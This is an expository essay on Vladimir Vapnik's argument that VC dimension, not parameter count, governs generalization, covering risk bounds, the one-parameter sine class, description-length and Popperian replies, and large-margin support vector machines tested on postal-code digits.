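# Vapnik's case against Occam's razor in statistical learning theory, and the replies to it

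## Occam's razor, learning from examples, and what Vapnik objects to

Occam's razor is the principle that, among explanations that fit the facts, one should prefer the simplest. It is named after William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century English friar and philosopher, although its best-known wording ("entities should not be multiplied beyond necessity") comes from later writers. Statisticians usually measure simplicity by counting free parameters, the numbers in a formula that they adjust to fit the data. A straight line has two and a parabola has three, so a statistician who follows the razor fits a line unless the data clearly curve.

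Vladimir Vapnik, who founded statistical learning theory with Alexey Chervonenkis in Moscow in the 1960s, argues that the theory of learning from examples does not support this preference. A learning method chooses its rule from a set of candidate rules, and in Vapnik's view good prediction depends on how varied that set is. Sets with more parameters are often more varied, but a set with few parameters can be highly varied and a set with many can have little variety. Much of the dispute concerns such cases. Some defenders of the razor reply that the number of parameters was never the right measure of simplicity, and prefer the length of a description in bits or a Bayesian average over parameter values. Others say that a set with little variety is a simple set, so Vapnik has only restated the razor in better mathematics.

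### The learning problem

Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik's *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) uses the example of telling women from men by body measurements alone. If the measurements are weight and height, each person is a point in a plane, labelled +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. A learning method receives m of these labelled points, the training examples, and has to return a rule that labels every point in the plane, including those of people outside the sample.

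The theory makes one strong assumption and few others. As von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) explain in *Statistical Learning Theory*, it assumes that the examples are drawn independently from a single probability distribution, which stays the same over time and which the learner does not know. The distribution can have any shape, and the measurements do not have to determine the label. If 60 percent of people 1.70 metres tall were men, a rule that used only height would be wrong about at least 40 percent of them, however many examples it was based on. Independence is the weakest part of this assumption. Handwritten digits from many different writers satisfy it well enough, but chemical compounds in drug research do not, because chemists select by hand the few that they test. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *A Useful Biased Estimator*, a 1999 review of Vapnik's best-known book, observes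 that everything depends on this assumption and that Vapnik does not discuss what to do when it fails.

The training error of a rule is the share of mistakes it makes on the training examples, so a rule that mislabels 5 people out of 100 has a training error of 0.05. The true risk is the probability of a mistake on a new person from the same distribution. The learner wants a low true risk but can compute only the training error, because the distribution is unknown. The obvious approach is empirical risk minimization, which means fixing a set of candidate rules, called the hypothesis class (Vapnik's "admissible set of functions"), and picking the rule in it with the lowest training error.

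This fails badly if the class is too rich. A class that contains every possible rule includes one that stores the training examples, repeats their labels and calls everybody else a man. Provided that no man and woman in the sample share exactly the same measurements, this rule has zero training error, but its true risk is about one half. This failure is called overfitting, and it also comes in milder forms. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf imagine a physicist who records the weight of objects and the force it takes to drag them over a rough surface. A wiggly curve passes through every measurement, while a straight line misses most of them by a little, yet the physicist will trust the line. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf ask in what way the line is simpler, and why being simpler should bring it closer to the true dependency. Occam's razor raises the same questions in general, and the training data alone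 cannot settle them, because nobody can compute the true risk of either curve from the data.

Training error can be misleading when the same data are used to select the rule. If a rule is chosen before the data come in, its training error settles near its true risk as examples accumulate, just as the share of heads settles near a coin's true probability. Empirical risk minimization instead chooses the rule with the lowest training error after seeing the data, and that error may be low by luck. Luck can have a larger effect when the rules in the class differ more from one another. A useful guarantee therefore has to limit the gap between training error and true risk for all the rules in the class at once.

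### Shattering and the VC dimension

Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted the different ways in which the rules of a class can label a given sample. Counting the rules themselves does not help, since a class can contain infinitely many, as the class of straight lines in a plane does. A class shatters a set of points if its rules can produce every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension of the class, written h, is the size of the largest set it can shatter, or infinity if there is no largest.

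Straight lines in the plane are the standard example. Each line gives two rules, one that labels the people on its left women and those on its right men, and one that does the reverse. Three points that do not lie on one line have eight possible labellings, and lines can produce all eight, so lines shatter the three points. If all three labels agree, a line with every point on the same side works. Otherwise one point's label differs from the other two, and a line can separate that point from the others.

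Lines cannot separate every labelling of four points, wherever the points are placed. If one of the four lies inside the triangle that the others form, or on its edge, call that one a woman and the other three men. Any line with the three men on one side has the whole triangle, and so the woman, on that side too. Otherwise, the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral. Label the two ends of one diagonal as women and the two ends of the other as men. A line separating the women from the men would have the diagonals on opposite sides, which is impossible because they cross. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore three. With d measurements per person, and flat surfaces in place of lines, it is d + 1, so adding waist size to weight and height raises it to four.

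Capacity is the general term for how many different labellings a class can fit, and the VC dimension is one measure of it. The VC dimension is useful because Vapnik and Chervonenkis found in 1968 that every class falls into one of two cases. A class with infinite VC dimension can, for every m, produce all 2^m labellings of some set of m points. A class with finite VC dimension h can produce at most (em/h)^h labellings once m exceeds h, where e is about 2.718. No growth rate between these two is possible. For lines and 100 people, the second formula gives fewer than 750,000 labellings, out of about 1.3 × 10^30 possible ones. If the labels were coin tosses, the chance that some line would fit them perfectly would be less than one in 10^24. A line that fits 100 people perfectly therefore almost certainly reflects a real pattern in the source, whereas a perfect fit by a class that could have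 fitted any labels is no evidence of one.

### The risk bound

Vapnik (2000), in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, turns this counting into a bound. Choose a small probability of failure η, say 0.05 for 95 percent confidence. Then with probability at least 1 − η the following holds for every rule in the class simultaneously, whatever the distribution:

true risk ≤ training error + √( [h(ln(2m/h) + 1) − ln(η/4)] / m )

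The square root is the capacity term. At 95 percent confidence it takes these values:

| VC dimension h | m = 10,000 | m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

With 10,000 examples and a VC dimension of 100, then, a rule with a training error of 0.05 has a true risk of at most about 0.30. At a VC dimension of 1,000 the bound is useless, since a ceiling of 0.63 is worse than tossing a coin. These figures are pessimistic because the bound covers every distribution and the worst rule in the class. Vapnik also gives a sharper bound for rules with few training mistakes. For a line that makes none on 10,000 people, it lowers the ceiling from 0.06 to about 0.014. Even so, such numbers are not good forecasts of the error rate. The formula is interesting because it depends only on the training error, the number of examples, the confidence level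 and the capacity of the class. It does not include the number of parameters or any feature of the chosen rule except its mistakes.

Finite VC dimension is both sufficient and necessary for empirical risk minimization to work whatever the distribution. Sufficiency follows from the bound, whose capacity term shrinks to zero as m grows. To see why it is necessary, suppose the VC dimension is infinite. Then for any m, the class shatters some set of 2m points. Suppose the source produces only those points, all equally often. A sample of m examples leaves at least half of them unseen, and the class contains a rule that labels every seen point correctly and every unseen point wrongly. Empirical risk minimization may choose that rule because it has zero training error, even though its true risk is at least one half.

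The qualification "whatever the distribution" matters here. In his 2004 lecture slides, *Problems of Empirical Inference Science*, Vapnik writes without qualification that generalization is impossible if the VC dimension is not finite. That is too strong, as his own next step shows. For one particular distribution, a finer measure of capacity, the VC entropy, determines whether generalization is possible. A learner can also use a class of infinite VC dimension by dividing it into pieces.

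Structural risk minimization is a method for choosing among classes of rules. Before seeing the data, the learner arranges the classes in a nested sequence, each containing the one before, with growing VC dimension. The learner then finds the rule with the lowest training error in each class, adds the capacity term to that error, and takes the rule with the smallest sum. Suppose that on 10,000 examples the best rule in a class of VC dimension 100 has a training error of 0.10, and the best in a class of dimension 1,000 has 0.02. The sums are 0.35 and 0.65, so the method picks the smaller class. With the same training errors on a million examples, the sums are about 0.13 and 0.11, so it picks the larger one. The penalty on capacity shrinks as data accumulate, so the method has no fixed preference for smaller classes. In *Universal Learning Technology*, a short 2005 survey, Vapnik adds that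 with more and more examples the method converges to the best possible solution even when the sequence as a whole has infinite VC dimension.

The theory leaves the choice of the sequence of classes to the user. Shalizi, reviewing the first edition of Vapnik's book, could not tell what structure the name "structural risk minimization" referred to, and complained that a general theory of learning ought to deal with the choice of hypotheses. The theory is limited in this respect. Low capacity keeps the training error close to the true error, so a bad rule can be recognised as bad, but it does not ensure that the class contains a good rule. If the women in the sample formed a ring of points around the men, the best straight line would still separate them poorly. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) bases its reading of the razor on this fact. It argues that a simpler class has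 better learning guarantees, but that these guarantees are relative to the class, so prior knowledge limits how far the argument can favour simplicity.

### Vapnik's objection, from 1995 to 2006

Vapnik's objection to Occam's razor became explicit only gradually. The first preface to *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, dated March 1995, does not mention the razor. In it, Vapnik credits four discoveries with a revolution in statistics, and one of them is the algorithmic complexity of Kolmogorov, Solomonoff and Chaitin, which measures an object's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. So he did not initially oppose every formal notion of simplicity.

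The preface to the second edition, dated August 1999, has a different tone. By then support vector machines, classifiers that Vapnik and colleagues had developed, were doing well in practice. They greatly increase the number of features, then choose a boundary with a wide margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest training points. After these successes, Vapnik writes, researchers became more determined in their criticism of "the classical philosophy of generalization based on the principle of Occam's razor". He adds that all the elements of the method had existed in the early 1970s, but it took twenty-five years to reach the "intellectual determination" to use them. In the main text, he bases the criticism on the claim that the VC dimension, not the number of parameters, is responsible for generalization, so classes with a huge number of parameters can still generalize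 well.

In the 2004 slides, Vapnik compares Occam's razor with structural risk minimization. He states the razor as "Do not use more concepts (parameters) than you need to explain the facts", and structural risk minimization as the advice to explain the facts with a function from the set with the smallest VC dimension. He then asks whether the VC dimension describes the number of entities, and answers with three cases. The VC dimension equals the number of parameters for linear rules, is infinite for a sine wave with one adjustable parameter, and can be far smaller than the number of parameters for linear rules with a wide margin. The 2005 survey repeats these cases, and in it Vapnik says that constructing support vector machines means acting against the razor's recommendation by increasing the number of free parameters.

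Vapnik stated his objection most fully in 2006, in the long Afterword he added to a new edition of *Estimation of Dependences Based on Empirical Data*, a 1979 book that had appeared in English in 1982. There he takes the razor's "entities" to be free parameters, and states that falsifiability in the VC sense, not the razor, guarantees generalization. He also concedes that the parameter version of the razor is often useful, a point his critics sometimes overlook. It can be useful in the linear case, for example, because each feature brings one parameter and each parameter adds one to the VC dimension, so counting parameters in effect measures capacity. Much of classical statistics deals with models of roughly that kind.

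Vapnik's reading of "entities" shifts slightly between these texts, from concepts to features to parameters. The differences hardly matter for linear rules, but they do elsewhere. A defender of the razor may fairly say that Ockham's maxim concerned the kinds of thing one supposes to exist and does not mention parameters. Vapnik's case is strong against the statistician's version of the razor, which is his target, but it does not automatically apply to other versions.

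"Falsifiability in the VC sense" borrows a term from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must risk refutation. Vapnik says that a set of points falsifies a class of rules if no rule in the class can produce some labelling of the points. Any four points in the plane can falsify the class of straight lines, but no number of points is guaranteed to falsify a class of infinite VC dimension. Corfield and colleagues show that the VC dimension differs from Popper's similar notion, the dimension of a theory. Popper's dimension is one less than the size of the smallest set that can refute the theory, whereas the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a woman of 60 kilograms and 160 centimetres, a man of 70 and 170, and a woman of 80 and 180 lie on one line when plotted by weight and height, with the man in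 the middle. No straight boundary separates the sexes, so Popper's dimension for lines is two, while the VC dimension is three. Popper also equated simplicity with falsifiability, and someone who agrees with him on that point could accept nearly all of Vapnik's mathematics and still favour simplicity.

### Three separate claims

Vapnik makes three claims against the razor, and they need different kinds of support. One is that the number of parameters is the wrong quantity to control. A single class whose VC dimension differs from its parameter count is enough to prove mathematically that the two are not the same, but finding out how often the difference matters in practice requires looking at what happens when people train large models on real data.

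A stronger claim is that simplicity as such guarantees nothing. Capacity belongs to a set of rules, while people usually call a single rule simple or complicated. Eight absurdly convoluted rules written down before seeing any data can produce at most eight labellings of any set of points, so the class cannot shatter more than three points. The bound therefore gives at least as strong a guarantee for whichever of the eight one picks as for a straight line picked from among all lines. Conversely, it gives no guarantee for a straight line that a learner happens to pick from the class of all possible curves, however plain the line looks. In this sense Vapnik is right that the theorem does not depend on the simplicity of the chosen rule. Whether the smallness of the class counts as simplicity is a further question, and the answer does not change the theorem. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's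 razor* says that it does count, while Vapnik prefers to speak of falsifiability.

The guarantee also concerns only prediction. In the 2005 survey, Vapnik contrasts classical statistics, which aims to recover the rule that generated the labels, with his own theory, which aims only for a rule that predicts nearly as well. He connects the first aim with realism in the philosophy of science and the second with instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for dealing with nature. The risk bound was never meant to help a scientist find the true law, so the fact that it doesn't mention simple laws is weak evidence against using the razor for that purpose.

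The last claim is empirical. In the years after the Afterword, Vapnik argued that many real problems have no simple solution, and that the best rule for them may be far too complicated to describe with a few parameters. This claim is independent of the other two. The VC dimension would differ from the parameter count even if every law were short, and finding that many laws are intricate would not by itself show that preferring simple rules is a bad policy when data are scarce.

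## A one-parameter sine function that can fit any labels

Vapnik's standard example to show that capacity and parameter count can differ is a class of rules with one free parameter, a. John Denker devised it at Bell Labs, where Vapnik worked in the 1990s. Burges (1998) also credits Esther Levin in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*. Each rule takes one measurement x and labels it +1 if sin(ax) is positive and −1 otherwise. This divides the line of possible x values into stripes of width π/a with alternating labels, so a larger a makes the stripes narrower.

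### Storing the labels in a

Place the points at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and let somebody else choose a label for each. Write cᵢ = 0 if the i-th label is +1 and cᵢ = 1 if it is −1. For m points, this value of a produces the chosen labels:

a = π(1 + 2c₁ + 4c₂ + 8c₃ + … + 2^m c_m)

Vapnik gives the formula for the points 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and so on. It uses powers of ten instead of powers of two but works the same way.

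To check it by hand, divide ax by π. The sine is positive if the whole-number part of the result is even and negative if it is odd. Suppose the three labels are −1, +1, −1. Then c₁ = 1, c₂ = 0 and c₃ = 1, so a = π(1 + 2 + 8) = 11π. At x = 1/2 the division gives 5.5, and 5 is odd, so the label is −1. At x = 1/4 it gives 2.75, and 2 is even, so the label is +1. At x = 1/8 it gives 1.375, which makes the label −1 again. The other seven labellings work too:

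| a | ax/π at x = 1/2 | ax/π at x = 1/4 | ax/π at x = 1/8 | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | + + + |
| 3π | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | − + + |
| 5π | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 | + − + |
| 7π | 3.5 | 1.75 | 0.875 | − − + |
| 9π | 4.5 | 2.25 | 1.125 | + + − |
| 11π | 5.5 | 2.75 | 1.375 | − + − |
| 13π | 6.5 | 3.25 | 1.625 | + − − |
| 15π | 7.5 | 3.75 | 1.875 | − − − |

The trick is easiest to see in binary, where 11 is 1011. Reading from the right, the first 1 is always present, and the next three digits, 1, 0 and 1, are c₁, c₂ and c₃. Multiplying by 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 moves the binary point one, two or three places to the left, so c₁, c₂ or c₃ becomes the last digit before it. That digit determines whether the whole-number part is even or odd, and therefore the label. The final 1 keeps the sine from being exactly zero at these points. The same argument works for any number of points,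 though a grows quickly: some labellings of 100 points need an a of about 8 × 10^30.

### What infinite VC dimension rules out

Since m can be arbitrarily large, this one-parameter class has infinite VC dimension. For any such class, no guarantee can cover every source and every rule with the lowest training error. For example, a source might produce the values 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/2^20,000 equally often, always with the label +1. After a learner sees 10,000 examples, some a classifies every value in the sample correctly and all the others incorrectly.

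A classifier with infinite VC dimension can still predict well. Burges's example is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new point the label of the closest training example. It fits any labels perfectly, so its VC dimension is infinite and the risk bound does not apply to it. Sine rules can also predict well if the learner chooses carefully among those that fit. If the correct labels come from sin(5x), a learner who always takes the smallest a that fits the data never goes above 5, and in effect searches a much smaller class.

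Sine rules have infinite VC dimension, but they cannot fit every labelling of every set of points. Corfield and colleagues overstate the result when they write that these rules shatter any finite set of distinct points on the line. Burges shows that no sine rule gives the equally spaced points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels +, +, −, +. Ignoring full turns of the wave, the first label requires a to lie between 0 and π. The second requires a to be below π/2, because 2a must fall in a positive half of the wave. The third requires a to be at least π/3. But then 4a lies between 4π/3 and 2π, where the sine is negative, so the fourth point is labelled − instead of +.

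Such arrangements are rare, however. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto state that a sine wave with adjustable phase and period can shatter any random collection of points on a line, apart from special cases. Leopold Kronecker's nineteenth-century theorem implies that sin(ax) alone can produce every labelling unless the points satisfy some exact whole-number equation, as 1 and 2 do because the second is twice the first. Points drawn at random from an interval have probability zero of satisfying one. So even for an ordinary source, such as x spread evenly between 0 and 1, sine rules can fit any labels on the sample with probability one, and a perfect fit is no evidence of a pattern. Vapnik calls such a class nonfalsifiable.

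### Limiting the range and precision of a

The capacity is finite if a has an upper limit. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let a be positive and at most A. As a increases from 0 to A, the label of a given point changes only when ax passes a multiple of π, which happens at most A/π times. With m points there are at most mA/π changes, each producing at most one new labelling, so the class can produce at most mA/π + 1 labellings of the m points.

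Shattering h points takes 2^h labellings, so 2^h can be at most hA/π + 1. The left side doubles with each extra point while the right side grows only linearly, so the largest possible h grows roughly like the logarithm of A. The formula for the points 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on shows how large an a is enough to shatter a given number of points, which gives a lower limit on the VC dimension. The last column of the table gives the capacity term from the risk bound for 10,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, calculated from the higher figure for the VC dimension.

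| Largest a allowed | Most label changes for one point | VC dimension | Capacity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 to 3 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 31 | 4 to 7 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 318 | 7 to 11 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 318,309 | 17 to 22 | 0.13 |

All four classes have one free parameter. The class with *a* up to a million has at most the capacity of a 22-parameter linear rule with 21 measurements.

An upper limit on a bounds the VC dimension only because x is also limited. The rule depends on the product ax, so if x can be arbitrarily large, even values of a below 1 can fit any labels. In that case, the VC dimension depends on how precisely the learner can set a. If a has b binary digits, there are only 2^b different rules, and the VC dimension is at most b. A computer that stores a in 64 bits therefore cannot shatter more than 64 points with sine rules. Rounding x has a similar effect. If x lies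 between 0 and 1 and is recorded to three decimal places, adding 2000π to a changes no label, so values of a above 2000π produce no new labelings and the VC dimension is at most 14.

Corfield and colleagues suggest in a footnote that one could limit the capacity of the sine class by limiting the precision of the parameter or by requiring a minimum margin. The margin requirement also limits a. If every training point must lie at least 0.001 from the nearest change of label, the stripes must be at least 0.002 wide, so a can be at most about 1,571, and the VC dimension is at most 12. The capacity of this class thus depends on the range and precision of a, while the number of parameters stays at one.

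### Counting bits instead of parameters

A defender of the razor can accept all of this mathematics and reply that the example only shows that the number of parameters is a poor measure of simplicity. A real number can have infinitely many digits, so counting a as one parameter doesn't measure how much information it holds. Apart from the fixed 1 at the end, the binary digits of a/π are the labels, so describing the value of a that fits m arbitrary labels takes m bits. No other way of writing a does much better for most labellings. The 2^m labellings need 2^m different values of a, and fewer than half that many bit strings are shorter than m − 1 bits, so more than half of the values take at least m − 1 bits to write down.

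Fitting 100 arbitrary labels in this way compresses nothing, because the sine function's parameter stores the labels in its digits, and a plain list of them also takes 100 bits. Lines in the plane can label 100 people in fewer than 750,000 ways, so once the body measurements are known, 20 bits are enough to specify the labels a line gives. If simplicity is measured in bits, Occam's razor favours lines over the sine class, even though lines have three parameters and the sine class has one. The same measure counts against Burges's "notebook classifier", which writes down the labels of the training examples until the notebook is full and gives all later cases the same label.

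*Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) extends the idea from labels to whole data sets, including scatter plots, sounds and images. The method rescales the data to numbers between 0 and 1, writes each in binary to a fixed number of digits, and joins the digits into one long number. For example, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.625 are 0.110, 0.010 and 0.101 in binary, and joining them gives 0.110010101, or 0.791015625 in decimal. Repeatedly doubling this number and dropping the whole-number part recovers the data. Each doubling moves the digits one place to the left, so after three doublings the number begins with 010, the second value. The paper then uses tools from chaos theory to turn the procedure into a smooth formula with one parameter. But the parameter needs as many bits as the data. A thousand values with eight binary digits each need a parameter 8,000 binary digits long, and the digits after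 those give no information about the next value.

This reply leaves Vapnik's first claim intact. The rule "+1 if x is greater than t" has one free parameter, t, as the sine rule does. The threshold rule's VC dimension is one, because it cannot label the smaller of two points +1 and the larger −1. Counting parameters makes the two classes equally simple, although the threshold class has a strong generalization guarantee and the sine class has none. The example therefore refutes the version of the razor that counts parameters.

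The example has almost no force against a razor that counts bits. Limiting a to b bits limits the VC dimension to at most b, and bounds based on description length lead to a similar conclusion by a different route. If anything, the bit count distinguishes more finely, since it can favor a = 3π over an a with a hundred arbitrary digits, whereas the VC dimension describes only the class as a whole. Vapnik can recover this kind of preference through structural risk minimization by ordering the classes, with a up to 10 first, then up to 100, then up to 1,000. But the theory does not specify this order, or which code a defender of the razor should use for writing down a.

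The two orderings can also differ. The number π(10^30 + 1) is short to write, so a suitable code gives it a short codeword, but it is far beyond any of these limits on a. Its stripes are extremely narrow, yet narrowness alone does not loosen the risk bound, just as convolutedness does not loosen it for a handful of rules written down before seeing the data. Neither the parameter count nor the narrowness of the stripes measures how many different labellings the learner can choose from.

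### Popper's two measures of simplicity

Popper measured simplicity by both the number of adjustable parameters and falsifiability, two measures that give different results for the sine class. In his 1934 book on scientific method, he argued that a theory is easier to refute when its set of curves has fewer adjustable parameters. Three points fix a circle and five fix an ellipse, so he held that it takes at least four observations to refute the hypothesis that planets move in circles and six to refute the hypothesis that they move in ellipses. Questions about simplicity, he wrote, "can all be answered if we equate this concept with degree of falsifiability". He preferred simple theories because they say more about the world and are easier to test.

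If both ideas are right, a theory with few parameters is easy to refute and therefore simple. Popper counted sine oscillations among the simple laws, and Corfield and colleagues object that he did so without considering how many points it would take to refute them. Popper, however, was thinking of curves through measured points, not of labels. If measurements are perfectly precise, one point on the curve y = sin(ax) leaves only a scattered set of possible values for a, and a second point will usually exclude them all. With any margin of error, this advantage disappears because, as Vapnik notes, a fast enough wave comes close to any chosen values between −1 and 1 at suitably placed points. Having few parameters then no longer makes a theory easy to refute, and anyone who agrees with Popper about simplicity has to choose between his two measures.

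Popper defined the dimension of a theory as one less than the smallest number of observations that can refute it. Lines in the plane have a Popper dimension of two and a VC dimension of three, and Corfield and colleagues show that the gap widens as measurements are added. The Popper dimension of flat surfaces stays at two, because three points on a line can refute them however many measurements there are, while the VC dimension is d + 1, where d is the number of measurements. With 100 measurements per person, the Popper dimension is 2 and the VC dimension is 101. The sine class has an infinite VC dimension, but Burges's four points show that its Popper dimension is at most three, so on Popper's measure it is almost as easy to refute as a straight line.

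Popper did not apply his own definition consistently. He gave the ellipse hypothesis a dimension of five because five points fix an ellipse. But three points on a straight line are enough to refute the hypothesis, since no ellipse passes through all three, so its dimension is strictly two. Corfield and colleagues point out that if measurements have a margin of error, the three points no longer refute it and the dimension rises to three, which is still not five. They add that Peter Turney had noticed the same confusion in 1991.

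Vapnik was slow to separate his notion of falsifiability from Popper's. In *Inductive Principles of the Search for Empirical Dependences* (1989), he linked his conditions for successful learning to Popper's principle of falsifiability. His 1995 book presented nonfalsifiable classes as a generalization of Popper's concept and remarked "how amazing Popper's idea was". Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik set out the differences in *Popper, Falsification and the VC-dimension* (2005), the first version of their comparison. In a note to the 2006 Afterword, Vapnik referred to that report and admitted that he had earlier conflated the two notions.

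One difference between Popper's falsifiability and the VC dimension is how they depend on the range of cases covered. For Popper, a theory that covers more cases is easier to refute, because it can go wrong in more places. The VC dimension can only stay the same or rise when the range of inputs grows, since there are more sets of points that the class might shatter. For example, the VC dimension of sine rules is at most 14 if x is a whole number of thousandths between 0 and 1, and infinite if x can be any number in that interval.

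Corfield and colleagues also suggest, more charitably, that Popper was not trying to solve Vapnik's problem. Popper's scientist looks for observations that could refute a theory, whereas Vapnik's learner receives whatever examples the source produces. A scientist who doubts that any sine rule governs some labels can look at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and those four observations may be enough to rule out every sine rule. If a learner instead receives points drawn at random from an interval, some sine rule will almost certainly fit them all, even if there are a million.

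## Large-margin classifiers in very high dimensions: reading handwritten digits

Support vector machines can have trillions of parameters and a low capacity, unlike the sine rules, which have one parameter and unlimited capacity. Vapnik describes tests on handwritten digits from American zip codes. The largest machines fitted about 16 trillion weights to 7,300 training images, yet they misread only 4.5 percent of new images. A statistician who counts parameters would expect a machine with that many weights to fit any labels and predict badly. Vapnik argues that boundaries that have to keep a wide margin can fit only a limited variety of labellings, however many weights they have.

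### The widest margin

If one line separates the women in a sample from the men, so do infinitely many others, shifted or tilted a little. A support vector machine picks the separating line whose nearest training point is as far away as possible. With d measurements, the boundary is a hyperplane, which generalizes a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. It is the set of points x where w·x = b. Here w is a list of d weights, b is a threshold, and w·x is the inner product, the sum of each weight times its measurement. Points with w·x above b get the label +1 and the others −1.

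Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not move the boundary, so one can scale them until w·x − b is +1 or −1 at the nearest training points. The margin ρ then equals 1/|w|, where |w| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The widest margin therefore comes from the smallest |w| for which w·x − b is at least +1 at every training point with one label and at most −1 at every point with the other. If no hyperplane separates the data, the "soft margin" version lets some points violate this condition and adds a penalty for each violation.

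In the solution, w is a weighted sum of training points, most of which have weight zero. The points with nonzero weight lie on the edge of the margin or violate it, and are called support vectors, which gives the method its name. Deleting any of the other points and retraining produces the same boundary.

### Why a wide margin limits capacity

Suppose that all the points lie in a ball of radius R, and consider hyperplanes that give a label only to points at least ρ away from them. Vapnik states that their VC dimension h satisfies

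h ≤ min(R²/ρ², d) + 1

With R = 1 and ρ = 0.1, R²/ρ² is 100, so h is at most 101 whether the space has a hundred dimensions or ten trillion. The ordinary figure for hyperplanes, d + 1, gives a smaller upper bound only when the space has fewer than 100 dimensions.

Suppose that boundaries through the centre of the ball, with a margin of 0.1, could shatter 101 points. Treat each point as an arrow from the centre, reverse the arrows of the points labelled −1, and add all 101 together. If a boundary gives these labels with this margin, every arrow extends at least 0.1 in the direction of w, so the sum is at least 10.1 long. Shattering requires this for every labelling. But adding the arrows with random signs is a random walk with steps at most 1 long, so the squared length of the sum, averaged over all labellings, is at most 101. At least one labelling therefore gives a sum no longer than √101,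 or about 10.05, and no boundary can produce that labelling with the required margin.

For h points, the same argument gives a required length of hρ and an available length of √h·R, so h ≤ R²/ρ². This limit does not depend on the number of dimensions. It rises by one if the boundary need not pass through the centre, and Burges shows that equally spaced points on the surface of the ball can reach it if there are enough dimensions. Only the ratio of R to ρ matters, since measuring people in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies both the margin and the radius of the ball by ten.

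### Calculating in a space too large to write down

If the margin controls capacity, a learner can add features freely, and extra features can help a great deal. When people are plotted by weight and height and the women form a ring around the men, no straight line can separate the two groups. But if each person is described by five numbers (weight, height, their squares and their product), a hyperplane in that five-dimensional space can separate them, because the equation of a circle sets a weighted sum of these terms equal to a constant.

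The number of features grows quickly as more pixels are multiplied together. An image of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 brightness values, and adding all their squares and products of pairs gives 33,152 features. With products of up to seven pixels there are about 16 trillion, too many to compute for every image.

In 1992 Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vapnik noticed that nobody has to compute them. Both training and prediction use the data only through inner products between pairs of points, and a simple formula gives those directly. For products of up to two measurements, the formula is

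K(x, z) = (x·z + 1)²

Take x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1). Then x·z is 5, and K is 6² = 36. Multiplying out the square for two measurements gives

1 + 2x₁z₁ + 2x₂z₂ + x₁²z₁² + x₂²z₂² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂

which is 1 + 6 + 4 + 9 + 4 + 12 = 36 for these two points. This is the inner product of two lists of features, each containing a constant, the measurements, their squares and their product, some of them multiplied by √2. For products of up to seven pixels, one raises x·z + 1 to the seventh power. The cost is 256 multiplications and a power, instead of trillions of multiplications. Functions that calculate inner products in this way are called kernels.

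Vapnik notes that M. A. Aizerman and two colleagues had used the same idea in 1964, around the time he and Chervonenkis developed the widest-margin boundary, and that nobody combined the two for almost thirty years. Another common kernel is the Gaussian, exp(−|x − z|²/2σ²), which is 1 when the points x and z coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ. This kernel's feature space has infinitely many dimensions.

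### The postal digits

The images came from the U.S. Postal Service, with 7,300 for training and 2,000 for testing. Burges, Corinna Cortes and Bernhard Schölkopf trained ten machines, one for each digit, to separate that digit from the other nine. The system then gave each new image the digit whose machine had the largest output. These are the results for polynomial kernels of different degrees, where the degree is the largest number of pixels multiplied together:

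| Degree | Features, each product counted once | Features, Vapnik's figure | Support vectors per machine | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 256 | 282 | 8.9% |
| 2 | 33,152 | 33,000 | 227 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 2.9 million | 10^6 | 274 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 190 million | 10^9 | 321 | 4.2% |
| 5 | 9.7 billion | 10^12 | 374 | 4.3% |
| 6 | 420 billion | 10^14 | 377 | 4.5% |
| 7 | 16 trillion | 10^16 | 422 | 4.5% |

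Vapnik's feature counts for the higher degrees are close to powers of 256, which count each product of pixels once for every order in which the pixels can be multiplied. Without the repeats, degree seven has about 10^13 features. This matches a footnote elsewhere in his book about a hyperplane in 10^13 dimensions with an estimated VC dimension of about 10^3. The argument is the same with either count.

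For each digit, Vapnik uses R²/ρ² to estimate the VC dimension at degrees two to seven. The degree with the lowest estimate was three for some digits and as high as seven for the digit 1. Across the ten digits, the lowest estimate ranged from 101 for the digit 1 to 1,445 for the digit 8, far below the millions or trillions of weights in the same machines.

The estimate was also a fairly good guide to the best degree. For five of the ten digits, it picked a degree that did at least as well on the test images as any other. For the rest, its choice made one to three more mistakes than the best degree, out of 2,000 images. The ten chosen machines made 184 mistakes in total. Using degree four for every digit would also have given 184, fewer than any other single degree, but only the test results could show this. The experiment is not a severe test of the method, because degrees three to six all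 gave similar results.

The parameter version of the razor does better here than Vapnik's discussion suggests. The linear rules misclassified 340 training images, the degree-two machines misclassified four, and machines of degree three and above misclassified none. Degree three therefore has the fewest parameters among the sets that explain all the training labels, and it also has the lowest test error. But counting parameters cannot explain why a machine with nearly 400 times as many weights as training images predicts well, or why going from 2.9 million weights to 16 trillion adds only half a percentage point to the error, or ten images out of 2,000.

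The degree-three machine has only 274 parameters on average, one for each support vector, but that number is a result of training. Before training, any of the 7,300 images could have become a support vector, so a learner who wanted to limit the number of parameters in advance would not have known which 274 to keep.

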